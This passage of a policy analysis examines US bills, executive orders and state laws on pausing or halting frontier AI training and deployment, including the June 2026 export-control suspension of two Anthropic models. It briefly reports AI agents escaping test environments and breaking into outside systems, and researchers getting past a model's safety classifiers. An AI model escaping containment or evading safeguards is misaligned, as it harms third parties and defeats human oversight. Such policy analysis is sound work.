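5. The secretary must lift the order once the company has met its conditions or the danger has passed.

Breaking an order could cost up to $10 million a day for each violation, and a wilful breach could bring up to ten years in prison, according to PolicyRisk.

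These steps allow a halt to training, but only on a small scale. A provisional order followed by a final one would last at most 135 days, so the six-month pause that the 2023 letter proposed would need a renewal. The secretary would also have to justify a halt separately for each model and company, and a fear that the whole industry was moving too fast would not be enough.

The bill defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with a weapon, engaging in serious misconduct without human oversight, or escaping control. The models in the Hugging Face attack had broken out of a test environment, which looks like a loss of control that OpenAI would have had to report if the models were above the threshold.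 But the attack did little damage, and the secretary could have suspended the models only after finding that they posed a present or impending risk of something far worse. A secretary who shared Amodei's fear of a much larger attack within a year might have made that finding, but one who shared Trump's view of the danger would not have.

Section 8 would also limit the government, because it would become the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. The White House relied on export-control law when it blocked two Anthropic models in June. If the same concerns arose after the FRONTIER Act passed, and they amounted to an imminent catastrophic risk, the White House would have to use section 8, with its written findings and deadlines. This would protect companies against arbitrary interference, but it would also give a president somewhat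 less freedom to pause the whole industry in an emergency.

The bill would also prevent states from imposing their own new transparency, audit and incident-reporting requirements on frontier developers. It does not limit the size of models, and the section-by-section summary describes no duty to negotiate with other countries.

### Data centres, kill switches and self-improvement

Sanders had earlier tried to slow AI through S. 4214, introduced on 25 March 2026, which would stop the construction of new data centres "until legislation is enacted that safeguards the public from the dangers of artificial intelligence" (U.S. Senate, 2026). Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat, joined him in announcing it. The moratorium would begin on enactment and would also cover upgrades to existing centres. PC Gamer's *Senator Bernie Sanders announces bill to pause US data center construction*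 describes its purpose as giving lawmakers time to write rules on AI and data centres.

A construction ban is easier to enforce than a limit on training, because inspectors can see a building site, but it is much less precise. A company with a large data centre could still train a frontier model on its existing chips, while a hospital group might be unable to expand its own computing. Over several years the ban could slow the growth of training compute, though companies might build abroad instead. The bill tries to limit this by restricting exports of advanced chips to countries without laws that protect people from AI's dangers. This gives other governments an incentive to pass similar laws and is the nearest thing to reciprocity in Sanders's two bills, but the domestic moratorium would continue whatever those governments did.

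Other proposals deal with one danger at a time. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, has a bill for a kill switch, which would shut down an existing AI system but not prevent anyone from training a larger one. Khanna and Abdul El-Sayed, a Michigan Democrat, have made proposals on recursive self-improvement. The Sanders-Casar bill addresses the same issue more bluntly. Casar said it would immediately halt the capacity "for AI to develop new AI instead of humans". Anthropic's waiting period, by contrast, only delays a new model's use in building its successor. To apply a rule like Casar's to a company where AI systems already write code and run experiments, officials would have to decide how much human involvement is enough.

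The bills with published terms differ mainly in what sets them off and who can end a halt.

| Bill | Trigger | What stops | Who decides | How it ends | Does it look abroad? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S. 2938 (Hawley, Blumenthal) | A model above 10^26 operations whose developer avoids testing | Deployment | Department of Energy runs the tests | When the developer complies; the programme lapses after seven years unless renewed | The summaries describe nothing of the kind |
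| S. 4214 (Sanders) | Enactment | Building and upgrading data centres | Congress | When Congress passes an AI safety law | Yes: chip exports depend on other countries' laws |
| H.R. 9925, FRONTIER Act (Obernolte) | A finding of imminent catastrophic risk from a model above 10^26 | Development, deployment or internal use of that model | Commerce secretary, subject to the courts | After 45 or 90 days unless renewed, or when the risk has passed | No |
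| S. 5493 and H.R. 10538 (Sanders, Casar): pause | Enactment, for systems at or above 10^25 | Training, modification and new releases | Department of Artificial Intelligence | When the department is staffed and its rules are in place | No |
| S. 5493 and H.R. 10538: ban | A system that meets the definition of superintelligence | Development and deployment | Department of Artificial Intelligence | Never | Yes: a duty to seek international agreements |

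### The arguments over a halt

The sponsors of the Sanders-Casar bill mainly cite the risk of losing control of AI. When Sanders introduced the bill, he compared the industry to a car speeding toward a cliff and said the driver should "hit the brakes," not merely slow down. Prabhakar also used the image of brakes in 2023, but to argue that they would let the industry go faster. Sanders told reporters that if the industry's leaders admit they are losing control, it is irresponsible to let them make their products more advanced.

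His office cited the summer's incidents as proof, according to MeriTalk. OpenAI's models had reached four publicly available services besides Hugging Face, Anthropic's Claude had broken into the systems of three organisations during tests, and a Meta model had hacked another company after a mistake in its test set-up gave it internet access. These cases are good evidence that companies cannot reliably contain their current agents, but weaker evidence for a ban on superintelligence, because none of the systems was superintelligent and better-designed tests might have prevented some of the break-ins. A supporter can reasonably answer that companies which fail to contain today's models are unlikely to do better with much stronger ones.

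The sponsors also distrust voluntary restraint. In September, Sanders's office said that companies had promised to halt development if safety fell behind, but that none had taken "meaningful steps" to keep those promises. That criticism was too harsh, since OpenAI had paused some of its training in August. Anthropic has since delayed a large run. But both pauses were short, each company chose its own terms, and both companies now want Congress to bind their competitors. This supports the sponsors' case for legislation, though not for their particular bills.

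Some people inside the industry endorse the bill. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a researcher in OpenAI's safety systems group, said that superintelligence could turn out extremely well or extremely badly and that people "shouldn't be playing such games". Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind who spoke for himself, expected an existential catastrophe on the present course and supported a ban for the foreseeable future. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), an Associated Press report, quotes both men. Their support carries some weight because they could lose their work in a halt, but both are arguing for the ban on superintelligence, and neither is quoted defending the pause at 10^25 operations.

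The main objection is competition with China. The day before the bill was introduced, Trump told the United Nations General Assembly that the United States was leading "by a lot" and would keep its lead, and he repeated his opposition to a "globalist scheme to control" AI. The Standard also points to his Executive Order 14409, which rules out mandatory licensing before new models are released, a requirement the Sanders-Casar bill would impose. The bill's sponsors can answer that it pairs its ban on superintelligence with a duty to seek a worldwide ban, but that helps them only after other countries have agreed. A better defense of the pause would rely on estimates such as ChinaTalk's, which suggest that China moves more slowly when American companies give it less to copy. Even on those estimates, an open-ended halt would be harder to defend than a short one.

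Some people who share the sponsors' fears also have doubts about the bill. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, said that Sanders and Casar "deserve credit for taking superintelligence seriously" but that "a more measured approach is necessary". Three weeks earlier he had called for an enforceable and verifiable deal between Trump and Xi to end the AI competition. He did not describe his alternative to the bill in detail. The FRONTIER Act is one possible alternative, since it would let the government stop a dangerous model without stopping all frontier development.

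The best argument that supporters of a pause have against the FRONTIER Act is that the government would act too late. It could issue an emergency order only after someone had found a danger in a particular model, and the tests for finding such dangers are unreliable. A pause does not require finding the danger first. However, the FRONTIER Act's orders would be much easier to defend in court than a pause and would cost most companies nothing. The choice depends largely on whether one expects warning signs before a dangerous model does serious harm. The Hugging Face attack was arguably such a warning, but OpenAI discovered what its agents had done only after they had finished.

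In early December Sanders told the Senate that AI was a "national emergency". He conceded that the experts' fears might prove misplaced, but said "I would rather be safe than sorry", according to Giella (2026), in *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*. That is a fair reason to accept some sacrifice for protection against an unlikely disaster. His critics dispute whether a unilateral halt is the safe option, since some of them fear a Chinese lead more than an American accident.

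### What happens to the bills in January 2027

All these bills belong to the 119th Congress and lapse when it ends on 3 January 2027. The Associated Press said the Sanders-Casar bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, where members had struggled to agree on much weaker rules. In early September, though, a bipartisan group of ten House members asked their leaders to speed up pending AI oversight bills, citing AI agents that had escaped their test environments, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*.

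Sanders says he will reintroduce his bill. Ansari, one of its original House sponsors, wants a pause and a ban on superintelligence at the top of the Democratic agenda "on day 1". With Democrats in the majority, Democratic committee chairs will decide which bills get hearings. The House sent the Sanders-Casar bill to its Oversight and Government Reform Committee, and Obernolte's FRONTIER Act to Energy and Commerce and to Science, Space, and Technology. If the new House refers them the same way, different chairs will control the two bills, and Obernolte's will need a Democratic chair's support to advance.

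## The fight over whether states may set their own limits

If the new Congress passes none of these bills, the states will be the only American governments that might still limit frontier AI. They have passed far more AI legislation than Congress has. The trade group CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Most dealt with subjects like deepfakes and chatbots, and no state caps the training of models. But since 2025 Trump and his allies in Congress have tried to use preemption, in which federal law displaces state law, to stop states from regulating AI. A broad preemption law would bar states from limiting frontier AI even if there were no federal limit.

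A state limit would be a modest substitute for a national pause. The Constitution forbids states from making treaties, so California could not bargain with China and would have to set its limit unilaterally. The limit could still slow companies that train models in the state, and it would give Congress a working example to copy or reject.

### The ten-year moratorium and its sequel

House Republicans put their ten-year ban on state AI laws into a large budget bill in spring 2025, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove it. The Institute for Law & AI called the ban unprecedented because of its scope and because it would have replaced the state rules with no federal AI policy. The institute acknowledged that Congress had blocked state rules purely to deregulate before. In 1978 Congress stopped states from regulating airlines' rates, routes and services, but that law covered one industry,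 whereas companies use AI in almost all of them.

Three weeks after the defeat, the AI Action Plan endorsed a narrower form of preemption, as the Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted. On 18 November Trump wrote that "overregulation by the States" was threatening the AI industry's growth, in a post quoted in the R Street Institute's *Congress Has Fresh Chance to Address AI Governance*. Supporters hoped to attach a single federal standard to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. The Alliance for the Future's *Congress Should Set One AI Standard Before It Is Too Late* argued for this approach, but Congress left the standard out of the bill.

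### What Trump did without Congress

Trump then signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. According to the Federal Register, he gave the attorney general 30 days to set up a task force whose "sole responsibility" would be to challenge state AI laws. The task force could argue that a law interferes with interstate commerce, conflicts with existing federal regulations or is otherwise unlawful. The Commerce Department had 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state laws. States with laws on the list would lose some of their remaining money from a federal broadband programme, though not the part that pays for building networks. Trump also told agencies to consider making other grants depend on a state's promise not to enforce its AI laws.

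Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that the president "does not have the authority to 'eliminate' state laws". He is right that the order itself could not do so, because displacing a state law takes a statute or a regulation authorised by one. The order could only make state laws more expensive to keep, by exposing states to lawsuits and the loss of grants.

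Trump also asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, to explain when its statute overrides state law. His theory was that a state deceives consumers if it makes a company alter a model's truthful answers. On 1 July 2026 the commissioners voted 2 to 0 to seek comment on a proposed policy statement, which would not bind courts. Under the statement, a law like Colorado's is "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme". EPIC answered that the commission had no power to preempt state law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

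On 20 March 2026 the White House sent Congress a four-page legislative framework, asking it to preempt state laws that impose "undue burdens" (eWeek, *Trump Releases Federal AI Blueprint to Shape US Tech Policy*). The framework's recommendations are not binding (Crossan, Franco and Serafino 2026, *White House Releases a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*). The law firm Alston & Bird reports that the White House wanted Congress to preempt state regulation of AI development, which is the part that would matter most for a pause.

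### From a three-year freeze to a federal floor

Obernolte and Trahan turned the idea into a 269-page discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, which they released on 4 June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). It would have barred states for three years from "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*. Trahan's office presented the draft in its *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) as a way to turn the best state rules into national standards.

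Readers disagreed about what "regulating the development" covered. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concluded that the draft could preempt the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* appears to count the Illinois law among those that would survive. The wording plainly covers a cap on training, but it is less clear whether it covers a duty to publish a safety plan. On 16 June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states warned that the industry would "almost certainly weaponize such a provision in court".

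When the sponsors introduced the FRONTIER Act in July, they had replaced the freeze with a narrower but permanent limit on state law. Section 9(b) would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for catastrophic risk disclosures, outside audits or incident reporting. States would keep their general laws, their rules for people who use or deploy AI, their protections for children and control over their own purchases. Rep. Trahan's office named the California, New York and Illinois laws as the clause's targets. Those states might still argue, based on the word "new", that their existing requirements could stand.

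The House text also leaves two gaps. The federal duties start at 10^26 operations, but the preemption protects every AI developer. A state could not require a company with a smaller model to report the theft of its weights, and the bill would not require it either. Large developers would have up to a year to publish their safety frameworks, but the preemption would take effect immediately. The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute, which supported the bill, wanted state laws to stay in force until the federal replacements were ready, according to a statement in Capitol Releases.

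On 19 November Trahan proposed floor preemption instead, which would remove only state laws weaker than the federal one. She has not released the full text, and Obernolte has not signed on. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that she may proceed without him. Democrats will have at least 259 House seats and 56 in the Senate, where most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster. Trump, who wants a ceiling on state regulation, could veto a floor. *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (Jung, 2026) argues that preemption will require a bipartisan deal. Without a deal, states remain free to legislate, and Democrats have just taken full control of six more state governments.

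### What the three frontier laws require

The state laws in dispute are milder than one might expect from the fight over them. The laws in California, New York and Illinois focus on large developers, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* finds that the June draft largely shared their definitions, including the threshold of 10^26 operations.

California's largest developers must follow the safety frameworks they publish and report serious incidents to the state, and the attorney general can seek fines of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, imposes similar duties and gives companies 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois lawmakers passed SB 315 in May 2026. According to DLA Piper, it is the only one of the three laws that requires outside audits.

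California and New York give no official the power to refuse a training run or block a release. The audits in Illinois appear to check a company's conduct without requiring the state's permission first. California could, however, fine a company that kept training past the level of risk at which its published framework committed it to stop. But the company writes that framework and can change it, provided it explains why.

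Legislators in California and New York had wanted stricter limits, but governors have so far done more than the federal government to keep states from gaining the power to stop a model. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut a model down fully and barred them from releasing one that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. New York's legislature approved a similar bar on releases in June 2025, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated it out of the final law.

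### Federal pressure on Colorado and Utah

Colorado's 2024 law aimed to prevent discrimination by AI systems in decisions such as hiring and lending. It did not limit frontier training, but Trump singled it out in his December order, saying it might make models give false results. xAI and the Justice Department both sued. Before any court ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement on 14 May 2026 that relies mainly on notices to the public. EPIC complained that it removed "many important safety and testing requirements".

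The lawsuits probably hastened the change, although Polis had doubts about the law from the start and asked legislators to revise it when he signed it. If so, the administration got much of what it wanted without winning its legal argument.

In Utah, the White House needed only a letter to stop a state AI bill. The bill, proposed by Republican state representative Doug Fiefia, would have required developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations to report safety incidents and protect whistleblowers. The largest developers would also have had to publish safety plans. On 12 February the White House told the state senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and thought it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill had cleared a state House committee without dissent, but it died in the Senate.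 Fiefia then beat a sitting state senator in a primary by 69.5% to 30.5%, and he plans to bring the bill back.

CCIA asked Connecticut's governor, Ned Lamont, to veto a broad AI law in May 2026, but he signed it.

### The case for one national rule

Obernolte and Trahan want to prevent "a patchwork of state regulations" (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*). The industry's headline figure is a CCIA estimate that preemption would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue that depends on CCIA's assumption of faster AI adoption. The estimate is therefore weak evidence about state laws in general and almost no evidence about a rule for the few companies that train frontier models.

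CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, gave a better example in a debate on 1 December, saying that some states require websites to verify users' ages while restricting the collection or retention of the data needed to do so, according to Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. A company can't easily satisfy both demands. The three states' frontier laws have not yet produced a conflict like that because the states borrowed from one another.

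The argument for national control is stronger for something as consequential as a pause. The legal scholar Kevin Frazier told a House committee that states should not take federal inaction on a national issue as an invitation to act. One state's cap could affect military suppliers, customers across the country and the government's bargaining position with China, yet voters elsewhere would have no say in it. Even Fiefia thinks Washington should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines. These are good reasons for Congress to set a limit or openly decide against one, but weaker reasons to strip states of their power while Congress does neither, as the 2025 moratorium would have done.

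### The case for state power

The best evidence for the states is that Congress has used their work. Trahan's staff described the June draft as an extension of leading state laws, and the FRONTIER Act keeps the threshold those laws use. Fiefia calls the states "laboratories of democracy" and says of a three-year freeze that "Three years is a lifetime in AI". By then, Congress had passed no frontier AI law in the more than three years since the 2023 letter.

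State experiments with AI rules have limits. A state can test a reporting form and learn within a year whether companies fill it in. It would learn much less from a compute cap, since companies could move their training to another state, and the disaster the cap was meant to prevent might never have happened without it.

State officials also make a constitutional argument. In the New York State Senate's *When it Comes to AI Policy, Congress Shouldn’t Cut States off*, a state senator argued that the 2025 moratorium clashed with the Tenth Amendment, which reserves to the states the powers that the Constitution does not give the federal government. But the Constitution gives Congress power over interstate commerce, and frontier models are sold nationwide. In *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), the Supreme Court held that Congress cannot tell state legislatures what laws to pass. It distinguished such commands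 from the 1978 airline law, which in effect gave private companies a right to operate free of state rules. The senator's objection would probably not defeat a carefully drafted preemption statute, but it remains a good one against a president acting alone.

### If a state capped training compute

Suppose California banned training any model using more than 10^25 operations on computers in the state. A run of 3 × 10^25 operations would be illegal there. Whether the ban survived would depend on which federal text, if any, became law.

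| Text | Would it void the cap? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ten-year moratorium, as the House passed it | Yes | It covered state regulation of AI models in general |
| Executive Order 14365 | No | It leads to lawsuits and lost grants |
| White House framework | No | It is advice to Congress, though a law that followed it probably would |
| FTC's proposed statement | Almost certainly not | A cap does not make a model deceive anyone |
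| Great American AI Act draft | Yes, for three years | A cap specifically regulates development |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Probably not, if it is a plain cap | Section 9 covers disclosure, audits and incident reports |
| FRONTIER Act with a floor | Probably not | A cap is stricter than a bill without one, but the text is unpublished |

The July text of the FRONTIER Act would still make the cap hard to enforce. If the cap's purpose was to reduce catastrophic risk, California could not require outside auditors to confirm that a company had stayed below it, or demand disclosures about training. The state would have to rely on ordinary investigations and informants. A licensing system, in which larger runs needed the state's approval, would be more vulnerable to preemption, because section 9 expressly covers approvals required "as a condition of" training. A company could also argue that any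 state cap frustrates Congress's aim of a uniform standard.

In his order, Trump told his advisers not to propose preempting state laws on "AI compute and data center infrastructure". California might cite that exception, but Trump probably meant local decisions about buildings and power supply. The exception applies only to the legislation his advisers would draft, so the Justice Department could still sue over the cap.

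If Congress passed nothing, the cap would still face two constitutional challenges. The first concerns interstate commerce. Courts strike down state laws that discriminate against businesses from other states, and sometimes those that burden interstate trade far more than they benefit the state. California would have a fair chance of defending a ban on training inside the state, because it would treat local and outside companies alike. A ban that also covered training elsewhere by companies that do business in California would be much more vulnerable, because it would regulate computers in other states, such as Texas. California could instead forbid the sale of models trained above the limit. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld a California ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, although farmers in other states raise most of the country's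 pork.

The second challenge concerns free speech. In his order, Trump objects to state laws that compel companies to disclose information or alter a model's output. A cap does neither, so it is less exposed to this challenge than the disclosure laws already in force. A developer could still argue that training is a necessary step in producing speech, so capping it restricts speech much as limiting printing presses would restrict newspapers. California would answer that its cap limits computation regardless of the model's output.

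A cap that survived both challenges might still achieve little. If it applied only to computers in California, a developer could rent chips in Texas for a training run.

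## Federal powers to stop a training run or a release

A state can cap training only inside its own borders, so a national halt would have to come from the federal government. Without a new law, a president could probably stop the release of a particular model for a few weeks, as the Trump administration did in June 2026, but has no clear power to stop a company from training one. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) takes a narrower view of federal power, concluding that agencies can regulate uses of AI in fields they already oversee, such as aviation or medicine, but that even restricting access to a frontier model would need an explicit grant of authority from Congress. Nine months after the paper was published, the Commerce Department restricted access to two models without such a grant.

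The table compares the powers a president might try.

| Power | Trigger | Who acts | What it could stop | Speed | Weakest point in court |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls | A risk that foreign militaries or spies will use a technology | Commerce secretary | Foreign nationals' access to a model | Same day | Using a model may not be an export |
| Defense Production Act | A national defence need for some resource | President, usually through Commerce | Possibly a training run, by sending its chips elsewhere | Days or weeks | Congress wrote the act to secure supplies, not to prevent work |
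| International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) | A declared emergency over a threat from abroad | President, usually through the Treasury | Dealings that involve foreigners | Days | The act exempts "informational materials" |
| Purchasing and funding | A federal contract or grant | Any agency | The government's own business with a company | Weeks | Conditions that reach a company's private work |
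| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) action | Deception of consumers, or unfair harm to them | The commissioners | Sale of a product | Months or years | A model in training has no consumers yet |

### The June 2026 suspension

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. According to *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), it was the same model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offered only to a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure companies. The public version had classifiers, smaller AI systems that screened requests and sent questions about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model.

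Amazon researchers found a way past those safeguards, and the company's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told officials about it, according to Reddie's *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (2026). The administration then tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release, according to an official cited in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*.

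At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring it to obtain an individual licence before giving either model to any "foreign person", including its own foreign employees in the United States. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties and did not explain why the restriction was necessary, according to The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone that night. Its other models stayed available.

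The letter did not forbid Americans to use the models. A company that checked its users' nationality could have kept serving citizens and permanent residents, so a president could not count on another such letter to cause a worldwide shutdown.

Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it understood officials were worried about the bypass. It said the technique had exposed a few minor software flaws that were already known and that other public models could find. According to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), Sacks said the bypass could make a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that officials also thought Anthropic had given Mythos to partners too closely linked to China,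 reportedly including a South Korean telecoms company.

Officials reportedly had no plans to restrict comparable models from other companies. The Pentagon had declared Anthropic a supply chain risk in February, and Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes speculation that the government was singling the company out. Because the letter was secret, that suspicion was hard to dispel.

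On 26 June Lutnick let more than 100 American institutions use Mythos 5 again, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's. Commerce ended the directive on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, after the public had been without it for more than two weeks. Anthropic had meanwhile trained a classifier to block the bypass, although the classifier also refused more harmless requests. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to models that could affect national security, and information about new ways around its safeguards, according to ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models*.

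Perez credits the restoration with proceeding in stages that depended on evidence, an approach that laws on stopping AI mostly neglect. He surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe and Asia and found that only seven imposed binding duties to stop systems. None fully explained when a system could start again.

### Whether using a model is an export

Lutnick's letter was an "is-informed" letter, in which Commerce privately tells one company that it now needs a licence. The department often uses such letters to block chip sales. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the two provisions Lutnick cited. The first, a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second, a regulation under that act, requires a licence when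 there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia.

The second provision does not obviously justify a restriction on Canadians or the French, and the first applies only if something is being exported. A person who types a question into Fable receives an answer, but not the model's weights or code. The Commerce Department advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought the department lacked that power.

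Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers Commerce's best reply, that access may give away some of the technology because it lets foreign laboratories copy a model's abilities by distillation. But an engineer can also laboriously reconstruct a program's source code from the version that a computer runs, and the regulations do not treat showing that version to a foreigner as an export. Rozenshtein offers a different theory, that individual answers could count as controlled technology if they contained information needed to build a cyber weapon. This theory would support restricting dangerous answers more easily than banning all foreign use.

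A challenger would still struggle in court. The 2018 act exempts most export control decisions from the ordinary law on court review of agency actions, so the challenger must show that Commerce exceeded its statute or violated the Constitution, not just that its decision was unreasonable. Legion LegalTech, an American customer of Anthropic with employees in Canada, sued on such grounds on 23 June. It dropped the suit after access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), so no judge ruled. Judges can act within days in an emergency, but a short halt may well end before they settle whether it was legal. This gives Commerce considerable freedom to impose brief halts even when its legal authority is doubtful.

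Export controls would do much less to a training run. They would most plausibly be used against a laboratory's foreign staff, because giving a foreigner the model's source code or, probably, its weights is a much clearer export than letting the model answer a foreigner's question. A letter could bar those employees from working on an unfinished model. That would hurt a company that relies on foreign researchers, but its American staff could still finish the run. Officials would also have to know about the run. In June they acted because researchers at another company had tested a product already on sale. Outsiders cannot usually test a model in training, and companies no longer have to report their plans under Biden's order.

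### What Executive Order 14409 does

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 ten days before Lutnick's letter. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), mostly concerns defending government systems, hospitals, banks and utilities against cyberattacks. Under Section 3, the director of the National Security Agency decides which new models are "covered frontier models", using classified tests of their ability to carry out cyberattacks. The designation does not depend on a model's usefulness for making biological weapons or its tendency to evade human control.

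A company can voluntarily give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. An earlier draft set 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). The Congressional Research Service warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part or if the review is too short to find the risks.

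Under section 3(c) of the order, nothing in "this section" authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for the "development, publication, release, or distribution" of new models. This only prevents officials from reading a licensing power into section 3, though people often describe it as a ban on licensing. Section 5 preserves whatever powers agencies have under other laws, so Commerce could demand an export licence without breaching the order. Even if Commerce had breached the order, Anthropic could not have sued on that ground, because the order creates no enforceable rights.

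A president could remove section 3(c) from the order but would gain little, because a president cannot create a licensing power that no statute provides. Informal pressure has gone further than the order. *Sovereign by necessity* (2026) cites reports that other leading developers have accepted government approval of the customers for their most advanced systems. Perez attributes OpenAI's June delay of GPT-5.6 to voluntary testing agreements that the company could have abandoned.

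### The Defense Production Act

Biden used the Defense Production Act only to collect information. In February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, threatened to use its stronger powers to make Anthropic supply its models for military work without the company's limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes those powers. The president can make a company fill government orders before those of other customers, which agencies do routinely. He can also make a company accept a contract, and can "allocate materials, services, and facilities" as he thinks national defence requires.

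Of the powers in existing statutes, the power to allocate materials comes closest to letting the government stop a training run. During the Korean War the government used it to ration aluminium and copper between military and civilian factories. In theory, a president could allocate advanced chips the same way, ordering a data centre to stop its 3 × 10^25-operation run and do defence work instead. But before controlling the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, the president must find that it is scarce, critical and essential to national defence, and that the military's needs cannot otherwise be met without serious disruption. A president who only wanted the chips to sit idle could not honestly make that finding.

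*Constitutional Law and AI Governance* reads the Defense Production Act as a way to secure supplies of critical materials, and cites critics who thought even Biden's reporting rules went too far. An AEI essay on the 2023 letter argued that nothing in the act clearly allows a president to stop a privately developed AI system. Rozenshtein adds that the act's broader allocation power is largely untested, and that courts are skeptical when the government claims vast authority from vague wording. The Supreme Court had recently applied that principle, the major questions doctrine, to strike down most of Trump's emergency tariffs.

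These powers also have two practical weaknesses. The maximum penalty for wilfully disobeying an allocation order is a $10,000 fine and a year in prison, so only the prison term would worry a large company's executives. The main powers also expire unless Congress renews them. The extension in force when Hegseth made his threat ran only to September 2026, so a president acting in December would need a later one.

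Hegseth's threat may have been useful to him even if a court would have ruled against it. Rozenshtein notes that other companies had reportedly agreed to the Pentagon's terms, which left Anthropic isolated. A president who wanted a pause could use the same legal uncertainty to pressure companies, but a company confident in its legal position could refuse to comply.

### Emergency powers, contracts and consumer law

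The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets a president who has declared a national emergency block transactions in which foreigners have an interest. The emergency must arise from a threat with a substantial source outside the United States. Chinese theft of model weights would qualify more easily than an American company losing control of its own system, which is what most supporters of a pause fear. A president could cite a laboratory's foreign investors or customers as the foreign interest, but that would be a weak basis for stopping work by Americans in the United States.

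IEEPA also exempts "informational materials". Federal judges in Washington and Pennsylvania relied partly on that exemption in 2020 when they blocked Trump's restrictions on the video app TikTok. According to the Harvard Law Review, IEEPA would have given Commerce an even weaker legal basis in June than export law did.

The Center for American Progress lists federal grants and contracts among the powers the White House could already use on AI. An agency can refuse to buy a company's models or write safety conditions into its contracts, but it has much less power over what the company does for other customers. Federal appeals courts limited Biden's vaccine mandate for contractors' employees, and a contract term that capped a company's private training runs would invite the same challenge. The company could also give up the contract. Anthropic released its most capable models four months after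 the Pentagon's action against it in February, which shows that a boycott can do little to a developer with enough private customers.

The FTC can act against companies that deceive consumers or cause them substantial harm that they cannot reasonably avoid. Its settlements have sometimes included strong remedies. In 2021 the photo app Everalbum agreed to delete models it had built from users' pictures, and in 2023 the pharmacy chain Rite Aid accepted a five-year ban on using facial recognition for surveillance. A company that released a model in breach of its own published safety promises would be an obvious target. To stop the release quickly, the FTC would need an injunction from a federal judge. It could not stop a training run unless the company had, for example, obtained its data by deception.

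### Antitrust law and a joint slowdown

The exemption Amodei sought in September was mainly from the Sherman Act, which makes it a crime to agree to restrain trade unreasonably. Companies face fines of up to $100 million and executives up to ten years in prison, and people harmed by such an agreement can sue for three times their losses.

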